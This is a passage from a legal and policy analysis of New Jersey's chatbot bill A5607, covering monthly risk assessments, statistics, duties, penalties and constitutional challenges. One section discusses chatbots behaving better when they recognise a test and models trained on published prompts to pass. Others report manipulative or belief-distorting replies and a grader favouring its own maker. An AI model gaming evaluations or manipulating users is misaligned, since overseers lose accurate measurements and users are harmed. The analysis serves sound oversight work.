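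Trials do not fit a monthly cycle. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study took 35 days to go from the first survey to the last, and the paper appeared about four months after the second wave finished. Trials also need many people to detect small effects. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,570 people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. Longer studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.ai and reached only 439 of them about a year later.

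It would make more sense for the state or a group of companies to fund a large trial every year or two. The trial could show which quick tests predict harm, and the Attorney General could choose the monthly metrics from those tests.

### Companies' analysis of their own chats

A provider can also search its real conversations for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15 percent of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.15 percent would be about 1.2 million people.

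These figures show how many people need careful replies, but not how many ChatGPT harmed, because someone may be suicidal before opening the app. If the figure doubled, ChatGPT might be harming more people, more people in distress might be seeking its help, or OpenAI might have improved its detector. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with these.

The quality of the chatbot's replies is a better subject for a monthly metric because the provider controls it, but the result depends on the comparison used. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance, as the company defined them, by about 80 percent in real traffic. When clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 42 percent fewer undesirable replies. Both figures may be right, but a company free to choose would probably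 publish the higher one.

A study of Anthropic's Claude shows that this kind of analysis can be fast. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They published the results in January. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a user's belief that the government was persecuting them. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

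In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential to distort got more approval than average. A monthly assessment based on user satisfaction could therefore give chatbots higher scores for the behavior it was meant to detect.

Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they could not see a user's dependence grow from month to month. OpenAI has described a similar difficulty in which signs of risk can be "spread across messages" that look ordinary on their own. A provider could link a user's conversations over time, but it would have to monitor that user more closely.

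### How many chats would a provider need?

Detecting rare behaviors requires large samples. If a chatbot tells users to keep their chats secret in one conversation out of 10,000, a provider would need to review about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior even once. (The chance of a sample that size containing no such case is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5 percent.) A store whose chatbot handles 500 chats a month would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing it in a given month, even if it reviewed every chat.

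Detecting a change takes a different calculation. If a behavior rises from 1 percent of chats in March to 1.5 percent in April, the provider has to distinguish the rise from ordinary variation. Statisticians commonly accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (the power). For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of chats needed in each month is roughly

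*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The answer here is about 7,700 chats in each month. By the same method, an audit of 200 goodbyes could reliably detect a rise at Replika only if its rate went from 31 percent to about 45 percent. With 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic could detect much smaller changes. A rise from 0.076 to 0.1 percent would take about 240,000 conversations in each month.

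These figures apply only if the chats are independent. If a provider runs 50 scripts 154 times each, the resulting 7,700 chats resemble one another and contain less information than 7,700 different conversations.

Testing every month also produces false alarms. If nothing changes all year and a provider runs 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. With ten independent metrics, a false alarm during the year is almost certain. Running each test at a stricter level of about 0.4 percent would keep the yearly risk on one metric near 5 percent, but the provider would then need about 13,600 chats a month to detect the same rise. The provider could use fewer chats by running a fresh test after an alarm and acting only if the result holds up.

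A fixed limit, such as letting a chatbot urge users not to leave in at most 2 percent of chats, has a similar problem. A chatbot with a true rate of 1.9 percent would test above the limit in about a third of months if the provider sampled 1,000 chats each month. The Attorney General would need to specify the sample size as well as the limit. Otherwise, a provider could keep its sample small and blame a bad result on chance.

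Large companies could meet these requirements with automated tests. The store's few hundred chats are another reason to let it rely on its vendor's assessment.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

Any such count depends on how manipulation is defined, and researchers define it differently. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and look for eight cues. De Freitas and colleagues count emotional tactics used when a user is leaving. Kran and colleagues include attempts to foster a sense of friendship with the user.

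The same chatbot could look safe or manipulative depending on the test. Suppose a companion chatbot greets a returning user with "I missed you! Talking to you is the best part of my day." DarkBench's categories would probably cover this, because the chatbot claims feelings and encourages friendship. But the greeting contains none of the eight cues, and the audit of goodbyes wouldn't include it. If the chatbot instead told the user that a risky investment was available only until midnight, the eight cues would cover the false urgency, but DarkBench has no obvious category for it.

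The Attorney General would have to settle this when choosing the metrics. The best metrics would track narrow behaviors that matter to users and that ordinary readers can recognize, such as discouraging someone from leaving or from telling her family about the chats. A single "manipulation score" would combine serious problems with trivial ones, and a company could improve it by fixing only the trivial ones.

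### Do automated graders agree with people?

Nobody can read 7,700 chats a month for every metric, so providers would use AI models as graders. How well this works depends heavily on what they grade. Kran and colleagues compared three AI graders with human annotators on 1,680 examples and found that, overall, the graders agreed with the annotators 86 to 89 percent of the time.

That figure makes the graders look better than they are when a behavior is rare, because a grader that always answers "no" will usually be right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by discounting agreement expected by chance; 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For harmful content, every grader had a kappa of at least 0.90. For sycophancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89 percent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27. The Gemini grader also rated Gemini models as less biased toward their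 own brand than the other graders did, which is a reason not to use a company's model as the only grader of its own chatbot.

Newer graders also have trouble with borderline cases. The one Akbulut and colleagues used was right on 94.8 percent of the clear examples that experts had labeled, but it matched human judgments on only 57.3 percent of a harder set. Human judgments were not a reliable standard either, since experts and laypeople showed essentially no agreement on a small sample of the harder cases. Even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But the two researchers who coded goodbyes agreed almost perfectly on most apps, which is another reason to use narrow metrics.

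When a behavior is rare, even a small grading error rate can produce more false flags than real cases. Suppose the behavior occurs in one chat out of 10,000, and a grader catches 95 percent of real cases but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other chats. In a million chats, it would catch 95 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A provider that published the raw count would overstate the behavior's frequency about a hundredfold. People would have to check a sample of the flagged chats to correct the estimate, which would mean reading users' private messages if the chats were real conversations.

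### Would a chatbot behave differently during a test?

A good test result is reassuring only if the chatbot behaves the same way with real users, and it may not, even without any trickery. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with AI models playing them, Gemini used manipulative cues more often. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people converse. The audit of goodbyes also used a simulated user, so its rates may differ from those real users encounter.

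A chatbot might also recognize a test and behave better than usual. Using the same scripts every month would make this easier and would let a company train its model to pass. Kran and colleagues published their prompts and suggest that developers use them to train dark patterns out of their models. This training could improve a chatbot, but its later score on the same prompts would be poor evidence that it had stopped manipulating people in other situations.

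The Attorney General could require one set of test prompts that stays the same, so that results can be compared from month to month, and another that changes each month and that providers do not see in advance. A provider could also compare its test results with a sample of real chats, with names removed. If its chatbot rarely begged test users to stay but often begged real ones, the provider would know it needed a better test.

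## What would a provider have to do, and what would a violation cost?

A5607 would apparently give the same duties to a company that builds a general assistant (the developer) and a furniture store that runs a customer-service chatbot on that company's model, though the work would differ greatly between them. Where the official statement lacks detail, the steps below follow the January model bill.

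### When the duties would start

The official statement gives no effective date. A New Jersey law that sets no date takes effect on the first July 4 after it passes. If the governor signed such a bill in March 2027, both companies would have about four months to prepare.

The statement mentions no exemption for small firms either. Only the security duty would clearly vary between providers, because safeguards must be "proportionate to the volume and nature" of the data the provider holds.

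### The developer's first year

Most of the developer's work would come before the start date, because the data rules would apply from the first conversation. It could proceed in this order:

1. Find every source of data that shapes the chatbot's replies, such as a user's location or her account with another of the company's products. Cut off each source unless the user has made a request that needs it and has consented. The software would need to distinguish what a user typed from what the company learned elsewhere.
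2. Build consent screens for outside data and, separately, for training. Accepting general terms does not count as consent, so the developer would have to ask its existing adult users before it trained on their chats again. It would also need the screens in every language in which it provides the chatbot, and a general assistant can converse in dozens.
3. Disconnect the system that selects ads from users' chats.
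4. Add a way to download chat logs, and a schedule that deletes them after two years. The schedule would have to reach backups, contractors' copies and any chats set aside for training.
5. Write a security program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The model bill would also require the developer to publish the program on its website, where too much detail could help attackers.
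6. Remove implied professional credentials from advertising and the interface, and test whether the chatbot claims any in its replies.
7. Assess the chatbot every month and post the required information online. That makes twelve assessments in the first year, unless the duty waits for the Attorney General's metrics.

It is unclear from the official statement whether the two-year limit in the fourth step covers chats from before the law took effect. If it does, the developer would have to delete every chat older than two years on the day the law takes effect.

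The other question is whether a provider could delete chats early. In the statement, a provider must "retain in a portable and readily-usable format" any of the user's chat logs. Winters and colleagues give users access only to logs that the provider has kept. Read literally, New Jersey's version could force a company that normally deletes chats after a day to keep them. That would be odd for a privacy law, so the sponsors more likely meant that whatever a provider keeps must be in a usable format.

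### What the store could not do alone

The store would have fewer chats and simpler software, but it would depend on the developer for part of almost every duty.

| Duty | What the store could do | What it would need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows | List the customer records its chatbot can open | Confirmation of what other data reaches the model |
| Consent screens | Write them and add them to its website | Perhaps a chat window that can pause for an answer |
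| Advertising | Stop using chats to choose paid promotions | A promise not to use the chats for ads either |
| Log access and deletion | Answer customers' requests and delete its own copies | Export and deletion of copies on the developer's servers |
| Security program | Protect its own accounts and records | A description of the developer's safeguards |
| Product claims | Choose the chatbot's name and instructions | A model that reliably follows those instructions |
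| Monthly assessment | Test the finished chatbot | Notice of changes to the model, and fixes for its faults |
| Publication | Post the required information | Facts about the underlying model |

The consent rule would be awkward even for routine questions. When a customer asks, "Where is my sofa?", her order record is personal data from outside the chat. Her question is an express request, but the store would also need her affirmative consent before the chatbot could look up the order. The store could probably ask once for permission to use order records to answer such questions, since the model bill allows consent to a "practice" as well as to a single act. Many customers would still find the consent request pointless. The Legislature could avoid this by exempting data about a purchase when the customer asks about that purchase.

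The store would also need to check its contract with the developer. Under the model bill, sending chats to a company that processes them on the store's behalf is not a sale. But if the developer also used the chats to train its next model, it would be processing them for its own benefit. The store might then be treated as having sold the chats, even if it received no money for them. An advertising network's tracking software on the chat page could cause the same problem.

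The store would also have limited control over fixing problems it finds in testing. Suppose the March assessment finds that the chatbot sometimes recommends cleaning upholstery with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The store could add an instruction against this or switch the chatbot off, but only the developer could retrain the model. If the developer replaced the model the next day without telling the store, the store would not know that its test results were out of date.

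### Does the bill divide responsibility?

A5607 does not appear to divide its duties between companies that share a chatbot. The official statement places every duty on "a chatbot provider," and the model bill does not divide the duties either. If a store and the developer of its chatbot are both providers, the state could pursue either of them over a missing download button. If the developer only rents out a model, it might argue that it is not a provider. If that argument succeeded, the store would be left with duties it could not fully meet.

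Other proposals distinguish developers from the companies that deploy their technology. New York's SB 7263, the bill on professional advice, would apply to those who own, operate or deploy a chatbot, but not to developers that only license their technology to them. Perkins Coie still expects disputes, because several companies may own, operate or deploy the same chatbot. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would extend liability to companies that deploy an AI system if they substantially alter or misuse it, according to the UIC Law Library. That would give the store a reason to use the chatbot as the developer delivered it.

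It would make more sense to give each duty to the company that controls the part of the chatbot it covers. The developer can best test and repair the model. The store should be responsible for its customer records, its consent screens and the instructions it writes. The two companies could agree to this division in a contract, with the developer promising to reimburse the store for penalties that the model caused. But a contract would not stop the state or a customer from pursuing the store, and a furniture store has little bargaining power with a large AI company.

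### Penalties and private lawsuits

A provider that broke the law would owe a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to the statement that Pizarro reprints. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop a practice or comply with a duty. A user harmed by a violation of "certain provisions" could sue in the state's Superior Court. If she won, she would receive the greater of her actual damages or $5,000 per violation, plus reasonable attorney fees and court costs.

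The statement does not identify the provisions that users could sue over. In both versions of the model bill, users could sue over the sections on data privacy and security and on transparency, but not over the section that contains the assessment duty. If A5607 follows the model bill, a user could sue the developer for selling her chats but not for skipping a monthly assessment.

A developer that skipped all twelve assessments in a year would owe $60,000 if each missed month counted as one violation. Proper testing of a general assistant could easily cost more than that, so the penalty alone would give a large company little reason to comply. The injunction would matter more, because a company that defies a court order risks contempt and further fines.

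The model bill by Winters and colleagues has stronger remedies than A5607's statement describes. It would let district attorneys and municipalities, as well as the Attorney General, sue providers, and would let users seek punitive damages for reckless and knowing violations. It would also treat any violation of the data or transparency rules as an injury to the user. A5607's statement refers to a user "who has been harmed," so a provider could argue that someone whose chats it kept for an extra month, with no other consequence, has no claim.

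### One violation or 10,000?

The penalty for breaking the data rules depends mainly on how a court counts violations. If the developer used 10,000 people's chats to choose which ads to show them, a court could treat this as a single unlawful practice, with a penalty of $5,000. If it counted one violation per user, the penalty would be $50 million. If it counted every ad, and each user had seen 20, the penalty would be $1 billion.

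The official statement does not define a violation, so it is unclear how violations would be counted. The wording somewhat supports counting by user, because the ban covers selling or keeping "a user's chat log." But the assessment duty concerns "the chatbot," which suggests one violation per missed month. A provider would argue that courts should read an unclear penalty narrowly. The sponsors could resolve this by adding a one-sentence definition of "violation" to the bill.

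Private lawsuits could make the total large even if the state's penalty were small. Each harmed user could claim at least $5,000. If all 10,000 sued over the ads and won, the developer would owe them at least $50 million, on top of any state penalty. Few people sue a technology company alone, although the award of attorney fees would make it easier to find a lawyer. The total would depend largely on whether a court let users sue together in a class action.

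Winters and colleagues would let a user recover $5,000 for each violation of the data rules, but only $5,000 in total for all violations of the transparency rules, unless her actual damages were greater. If a chatbot told a user in four conversations that it was a nurse, she would receive $5,000. There is no such limit in A5607's statement, so the same user might receive $20,000 in New Jersey if the bill lets users sue over a chatbot's claims to be a professional.

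The store would face the same amounts as the developer but have far less money to pay them. If it handled 500 chats a month, each with a different customer, and looked up orders without proper consent for a year, it would have affected 6,000 people. The state's penalty could be $5,000 in total, which would barely affect the developer, or $5,000 per person, which would come to $30 million and bankrupt most furniture stores.

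California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, sets a lower amount. According to the National Law Review, it lets users sue for $1,000 per violation plus attorney fees and costs, but it exempts commercial and technical bots. The store would therefore face no such claims in California. EPIC's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation* excerpts a Gadget Review article that repeats a warning, first reported by the ABA Journal, that A5607's damages would create "outsized litigation exposure." The criticism is fair if courts count violations by user, since the amount would not depend on how serious the violation was or how much the provider could pay.

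### Liability when a chatbot injures someone

A5607 would classify chatbots as products, so an injured user could sue without proving that the provider was careless. In an ordinary product liability case, she would still have to prove that the product was defective, for example because it was unsafely designed or lacked a necessary warning.

The model bill goes further and would make a provider pay for any injury its chatbot caused, however careful the provider had been. It does not mention a defect. Giella reports that A5607 would also cover providers that had not distributed the chatbot directly to the user. A customer who mixed bleach and ammonia on a store chatbot's advice and inhaled the gas could therefore sue the store, and probably the developer too if it counts as a provider.

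The store might seek dismissal from the case. New Jersey law already lets some sellers avoid strict liability by identifying the manufacturer. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists this kind of dismissal among several that have helped defendants, and predicts that such procedural routes to dismissal will narrow. The store's own instructions could also count against it, because it would have helped design the chatbot that gave the advice.

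Completing every monthly assessment would not protect either company from such a lawsuit. The March finding about bleach could help the customer prove that the chatbot's advice caused her injury. If the companies had done nothing about the finding, she could also use it to argue for punitive damages under the state's general law.

Such records give a company a reason not to look closely for risks, but strict liability weakens that reason. Under negligence law, a company that never discovered a danger can argue that it behaved reasonably. Under strict liability, reasonable care is no defense, so the company must pay for the injury whether or not it knew of the danger. Finding the danger first gives it a chance to prevent the injury. The liability rule and the assessments would work together best if companies expected injured users to sue and win often enough to make testing worthwhile.

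### NetChoice's objection in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (H.B. 5044, 2026) contains the same liability rule as A5607 in nearly the same words. Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced it on 10 February. The bill covers only liability and has no data rules, monthly assessments or fixed damages. An injured user could sue for actual damages, an injunction and attorney fees.

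The trade association NetChoice contrasts chatbots with brake pads in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026). It argues that a brake pad stays the same after it leaves the factory and investigators can trace an accident to it, while the same chatbot reply may help one person and harm another, depending on their circumstances and how they interpret it. NetChoice also objects that the Illinois bill does not explain what happens when a user misuses a chatbot or ignores its warnings. It predicts that companies would avoid developing AI applications "rather than face unlimited liability." NetChoice would prefer narrow amendments to negligence or consumer protection law.

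Supporters of the model bill reply that companies choose to release chatbots and should pay when the chatbots hurt people, just as a manufacturer should pay when its charger starts a fire. Barnes, the consultant Giella interviewed, similarly said that customers who get bad advice "care who is responsible," not whether the advice came from a person or a model.

NetChoice is less convincing when it argues that a chatbot's unpredictability should spare its maker from liability. If nobody can predict every failure, somebody will bear the losses from the failures that remain. A company can test its chatbot, buy insurance and spread the cost across millions of users, while an injured user can do none of this. NetChoice also considers strict liability suitable for pharmaceuticals, even though the same drug can cure one patient and injure another.

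But the comparison with drugs also shows a weakness in the model bill. A drug company does not normally have to pay a patient for a side effect unless the patient shows that the drug was defective or its warnings were inadequate. The charger that catches fire in the supporters' example is defective too. Neither example justifies making a provider pay for any injury its chatbot causes, even one caused by accurate advice with a clear warning.

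New Jersey could address much of this objection by still treating chatbots as products but requiring an injured user to prove a defect. The customer who inhaled the gas would probably still win, because a chatbot that recommends a toxic mixture is plainly unsafe. The change would matter more for someone who became depressed after months of ordinary, friendly conversation, because that person would have to show what was wrong with the chatbot's design.

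## Could the courts or federal law block these rules?

A court is more likely to block parts of A5607 than the whole bill. The ban on selling chat logs and the limits on false professional claims look fairly safe. The advertising ban, the parental consent rule and any duty to change what a chatbot tells people are easier to challenge in court. No federal law clearly overrides the bill, although the Trump administration opposes much state regulation of AI.

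Most challenges would rest on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech or compel it. Courts apply different tests to different rules. A state can usually require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. It can restrict truthful advertising only if the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, requires the state to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail it.

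The closest precedents come from California, where NetChoice has been challenging a children's privacy law since 2022. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has ruled on that law twice. New Jersey is in the Third Circuit, so judges there could follow or reject those rulings.

### Assessments and publication

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to report on the risks their online services posed to children. Each report had to address eight factors, including whether a service could expose children to harmful content, and the company had to plan how to reduce the risks before children used the service. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit kept this requirement blocked while the lawsuit continued.

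The judges found that the reports compelled companies to give opinions on a controversial subject, even though the reports would be kept confidential. They used California's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material about them. A company could not assess that risk without deciding which material was harmful. The duty to reduce the risk also made companies censor material for the state. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters.

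A provider would argue that A5607's monthly assessment has the same faults. "Risks of harm to users" is as much a matter of opinion as the "material detriment" in California's law, and a chatbot harms people mostly through what it tells them. If the Attorney General's rules barred a companion app from telling users "I'll miss you," the state would be deciding what the app may say. The provider might also have to publish criticism of its own product.

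New Jersey could reply that the Ninth Circuit objected to reports about children's exposure to disfavored speech, much of it written by other people. The judges wrote that requiring companies to measure and disclose other types of risk "might not create a problem." They left open whether a state could require a narrower report on design features that prolong children's use of a product. The Attorney General would choose the metrics, so a provider could report, for example, that its chatbot discouraged users from leaving in 9 percent of test conversations, without saying whether that was harmful.

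New Jersey has the better argument for requiring narrow measurements, because a count made under a fixed definition is close to a factual disclosure. Providers have the better case against rules that require them to give their own views on every possible harm. They would also have a strong case against orders to change a chatbot's lawful replies, if courts treat those replies as speech.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. The report requirement in the children's law was still blocked in March 2026. But Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) counted 18 state consumer privacy laws that require risk assessments for certain high-risk uses of data, and the Ninth Circuit said the fear that its ruling on the children's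 law threatened such laws was misguided.

To defeat a law on its face, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. This would be another obstacle for a provider that sued before the Attorney General had written any rules, because a court might not know what the assessment required.

### Vague wording

Courts can also block a law because people cannot tell what it prohibits. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit kept California from enforcing limits on using children's data in ways "materially detrimental" to their well-being. The phrase might cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. The judges also rejected exceptions for uses in "the best interests of children." A family court can apply that standard to one child after hearing evidence, but a company would have to apply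 it to every child who might use its service.

The court blocked California's ban on dark patterns for similar reasons, although the state had defined the term in almost the same words as the model bill. The definition did not specify which harms counted as "materially detrimental."

Most of A5607's data rules avoid this problem. A company can understand a ban on selling chat logs or a two-year limit on keeping them. The model bill uses the term "dark pattern" only to decide whether consent is valid, so a provider would not have to predict harm to a child's well-being. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that the judges faulted particular terms and did not find that limits on data burdened companies' speech. EPIC filed a brief in the case, but its reading of the decision is fair.

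"Risks of harm" is much vaguer, and a provider that misread it could owe $5,000 per violation. The Attorney General could remove much of the vagueness by defining the risks, but the Legislature could do so more securely by naming them in the bill.

### Selling and using personal data

The leading precedent against the data rules is *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 US Supreme Court case. Unless a doctor consented, Vermont barred pharmacies from selling that doctor's prescribing records for use in marketing and barred drug companies from marketing with them. Researchers and some others could still obtain the records. The Court struck down the law 6–3 because it singled out marketers and their message. The Court also treated creating and sharing information as speech, which gives chatbot companies an argument against almost any limit on data.

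A5607's ban on selling chat logs is easier to defend because it applies to every buyer. In *Sorrell*, the Court suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed sales or disclosures only in a few narrow circumstances. A user's confessions to a chatbot are also more private than a doctor's prescribing habits. EPIC's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a brief in the California case, cites *King v. General Information Services*. In that case, a federal trial court in Pennsylvania upheld a federal limit on reporting old arrest records in background checks, despite *Sorrell*. Pennsylvania, like New Jersey, is in the Third Circuit, though a trial court's decision does not bind other judges.

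New Jersey is already defending another privacy law in the Third Circuit. Daniel's Law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers ask businesses not to disclose their home addresses or unpublished phone numbers. EPIC's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp., et al. v. We Inform LLC, et al* explains that New Jersey and other states passed such laws after a disgruntled lawyer murdered a judge's son. In its brief in *Atlas Data Privacy v. We Inform* (2025), the state argues that privacy laws have long coexisted with the First Amendment and that most applications of Daniel's Law affect only commercial speech.

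A federal trial court in New Jersey upheld Daniel's Law on its face, and the companies appealed. The Third Circuit then asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to interpret the law, and that court heard arguments in March 2026, according to Law360's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp, et al v. We Inform, LLC, et al*. In April, a federal court in the state ruled that the law was constitutional even as applied to fundraising organizations, whose speech is political (Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit*, 2026). These rulings favor A5607, but New Jersey can show a closer link between disclosing a judge's address and violence than between storing a chat and injury.

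Companies might also cite an August 2026 decision in which the Second Circuit struck down a New York City law that made delivery services such as DoorDash hand over customers' personal information to other businesses. WLF (2026), a legal group that filed a brief against the law, celebrated the result as a victory for privacy as well as free speech. The decision therefore gives little support to a company that wants to sell its users' chats, since a law that forces a company to disclose data is very different from one that stops it from doing so.

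The ban on using chats to choose ads is more vulnerable. Like Vermont's law, it singles out marketing. Under the model bill's wording, a provider could analyze a chat to recommend a free service but not to select a paid ad. The ban applies even if the user would consent to the ad, so the provider could argue that it restricts more speech than necessary.

New Jersey would argue that companies could still advertise to everyone and that the ban protects what users confide. But the ban also covers chats in which users confide nothing. Apart from the limits on children's access, it is the data rule most likely to fail. An exception for informed consent would help, although Vermont's law was struck down despite having one.

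### Parental consent

If New Jersey followed the model bill and required parental consent for users under 18, a 17-year-old would need permission to ask a chatbot about history or politics. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that states may protect children but have no general power to restrict the ideas children may encounter. NetChoice would argue that a chatbot deserves at least as much protection as a video game.

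The state could reply that its rule concerns data and applies whatever the chatbot discusses. In the 2026 decision, the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on a California rule that required companies to either estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections designed for children. The judges were not convinced that this rule prevented access to any content. A5607's parental consent rule would be harder to defend on that ground, because a child would need consent to use a chatbot at all. Limiting the rule to children under 13 would reduce the legal risk, because federal law already has a similar rule for that age group.

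### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

Many of these arguments depend on whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's replies were protected speech. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida said she was not prepared to rule that they were so early in the case. She let product liability claims about the app's design continue, but distinguished them from claims about ideas expressed in the conversations.

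The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. It is not a final ruling on whether chatbot output is speech, and no federal appeals court appears to have resolved the question since.

The argument for protection is that people use chatbots to get information and to write, and the First Amendment protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. Developers also choose what their models should and should not output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some choices by social media companies about what to show users as protected expression.

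The argument against giving chatbot replies First Amendment protection is that nobody at the company chooses or sees a particular reply before it reaches the user. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same protection should apply when a company lets an AI system make its decisions. But this argument weakens the claim that the reply is the company's own message more than it weakens the user's right to receive it. Courts will probably protect many chatbot replies because of that right, while giving states more freedom to regulate features such as timers, notifications and paid upgrades.

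The answer also affects the bill's liability rule. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, so a publisher was not strictly liable to two people who picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its encyclopedia. A provider could compare its chatbot's advice to that book. An injured user could reply that a chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, questions her, remembers her and adapts to her. That distinction is convincing for a design that deepens dependence, but less so for a single wrong answer.

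### Professional claims and notices

States have much more freedom to restrict misleading commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Ninth Circuit explained in 2024 that speech is more likely to be commercial if it is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. An app's advertisement for "Dr. Maya, your licensed therapist" meets all three conditions. If no licensed therapist is involved, New Jersey could almost certainly ban the claim.

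The model bill's version is vulnerable where it covers true claims. In *Ibanez v. Florida* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled for a lawyer whom Florida had disciplined for truthfully advertising that she was a certified public accountant and a certified financial planner. The hospital whose nurses check its chatbot's answers would have a similar defense, and the company whose chats never leave the user's phone might too.

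Role-play that a user requested is not advertising, so a court would probably treat a pretend therapist's lines as ordinary fiction.

If A5607 includes the model bill's notice, a short statement that the user is talking to a chatbot should be easy to defend because it is factual. The notice's frequency and size could be harder to defend. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked California from requiring unlicensed pregnancy centers to state in their advertising that they had no medical license. It found the rule unduly burdensome, partly because the notice could drown out a center's own message and might have to appear in as many as 13 languages. Chatbot companies could raise the same objection to a notice shown every hour in text as large as a website's headline.

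### The president's order and Congress

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, set up a process for challenging state AI laws but did not cancel any of them. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Attorney General's memo establishing it, repeats the president's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes."

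JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* says the task force cannot displace a state law by itself. The government must sue and persuade a court to block the law. An executive order is not an act of Congress, so the president's preference for uniformity does not override New Jersey's rules.

The Justice Department has intervened in one such case, a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed against Colorado on 9 April 2026. The challenged law required AI companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." It was the only state law the president's order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

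The federal government's argument against Colorado would not work against A5607. The government alleged that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between racial and other groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A5607's ban on discrimination protects users who refuse to let a company train on their chats, and it does not require providers to classify anyone by race or sex.

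Other parts of the president's order fit A5607 better. They target state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The Justice Department could challenge the publication duty as a compelled disclosure, but it would have to win the same compelled-speech argument that NetChoice would make. The order also puts some federal broadband funding at risk for states with onerous AI laws, which might worry legislators even if the bill could survive in court. The task force can't challenge A5607 until it becomes law.

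Congress can override state AI laws, but it appears not to have passed a general law doing so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026, the administration released its National AI Legislative Framework, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes as part of the administration's broader approach to state rules. Foushee's *People-First Chatbot Act* would instead apply the model bill's approach nationwide. Depending on its wording, a future federal law could replace A5607, preserve it or set a minimum that New Jersey could exceed.

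Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content that someone else provided. A chatbot provider could try to use this protection, but the provider's own system generates the replies. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, refused to apply Section 230 to videos that TikTok's algorithm had recommended, because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own expression. The decision would make Section 230 a weak defense in New Jersey, but it would also help a provider argue that its chatbot's replies are protected speech.

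### Users and companies outside New Jersey

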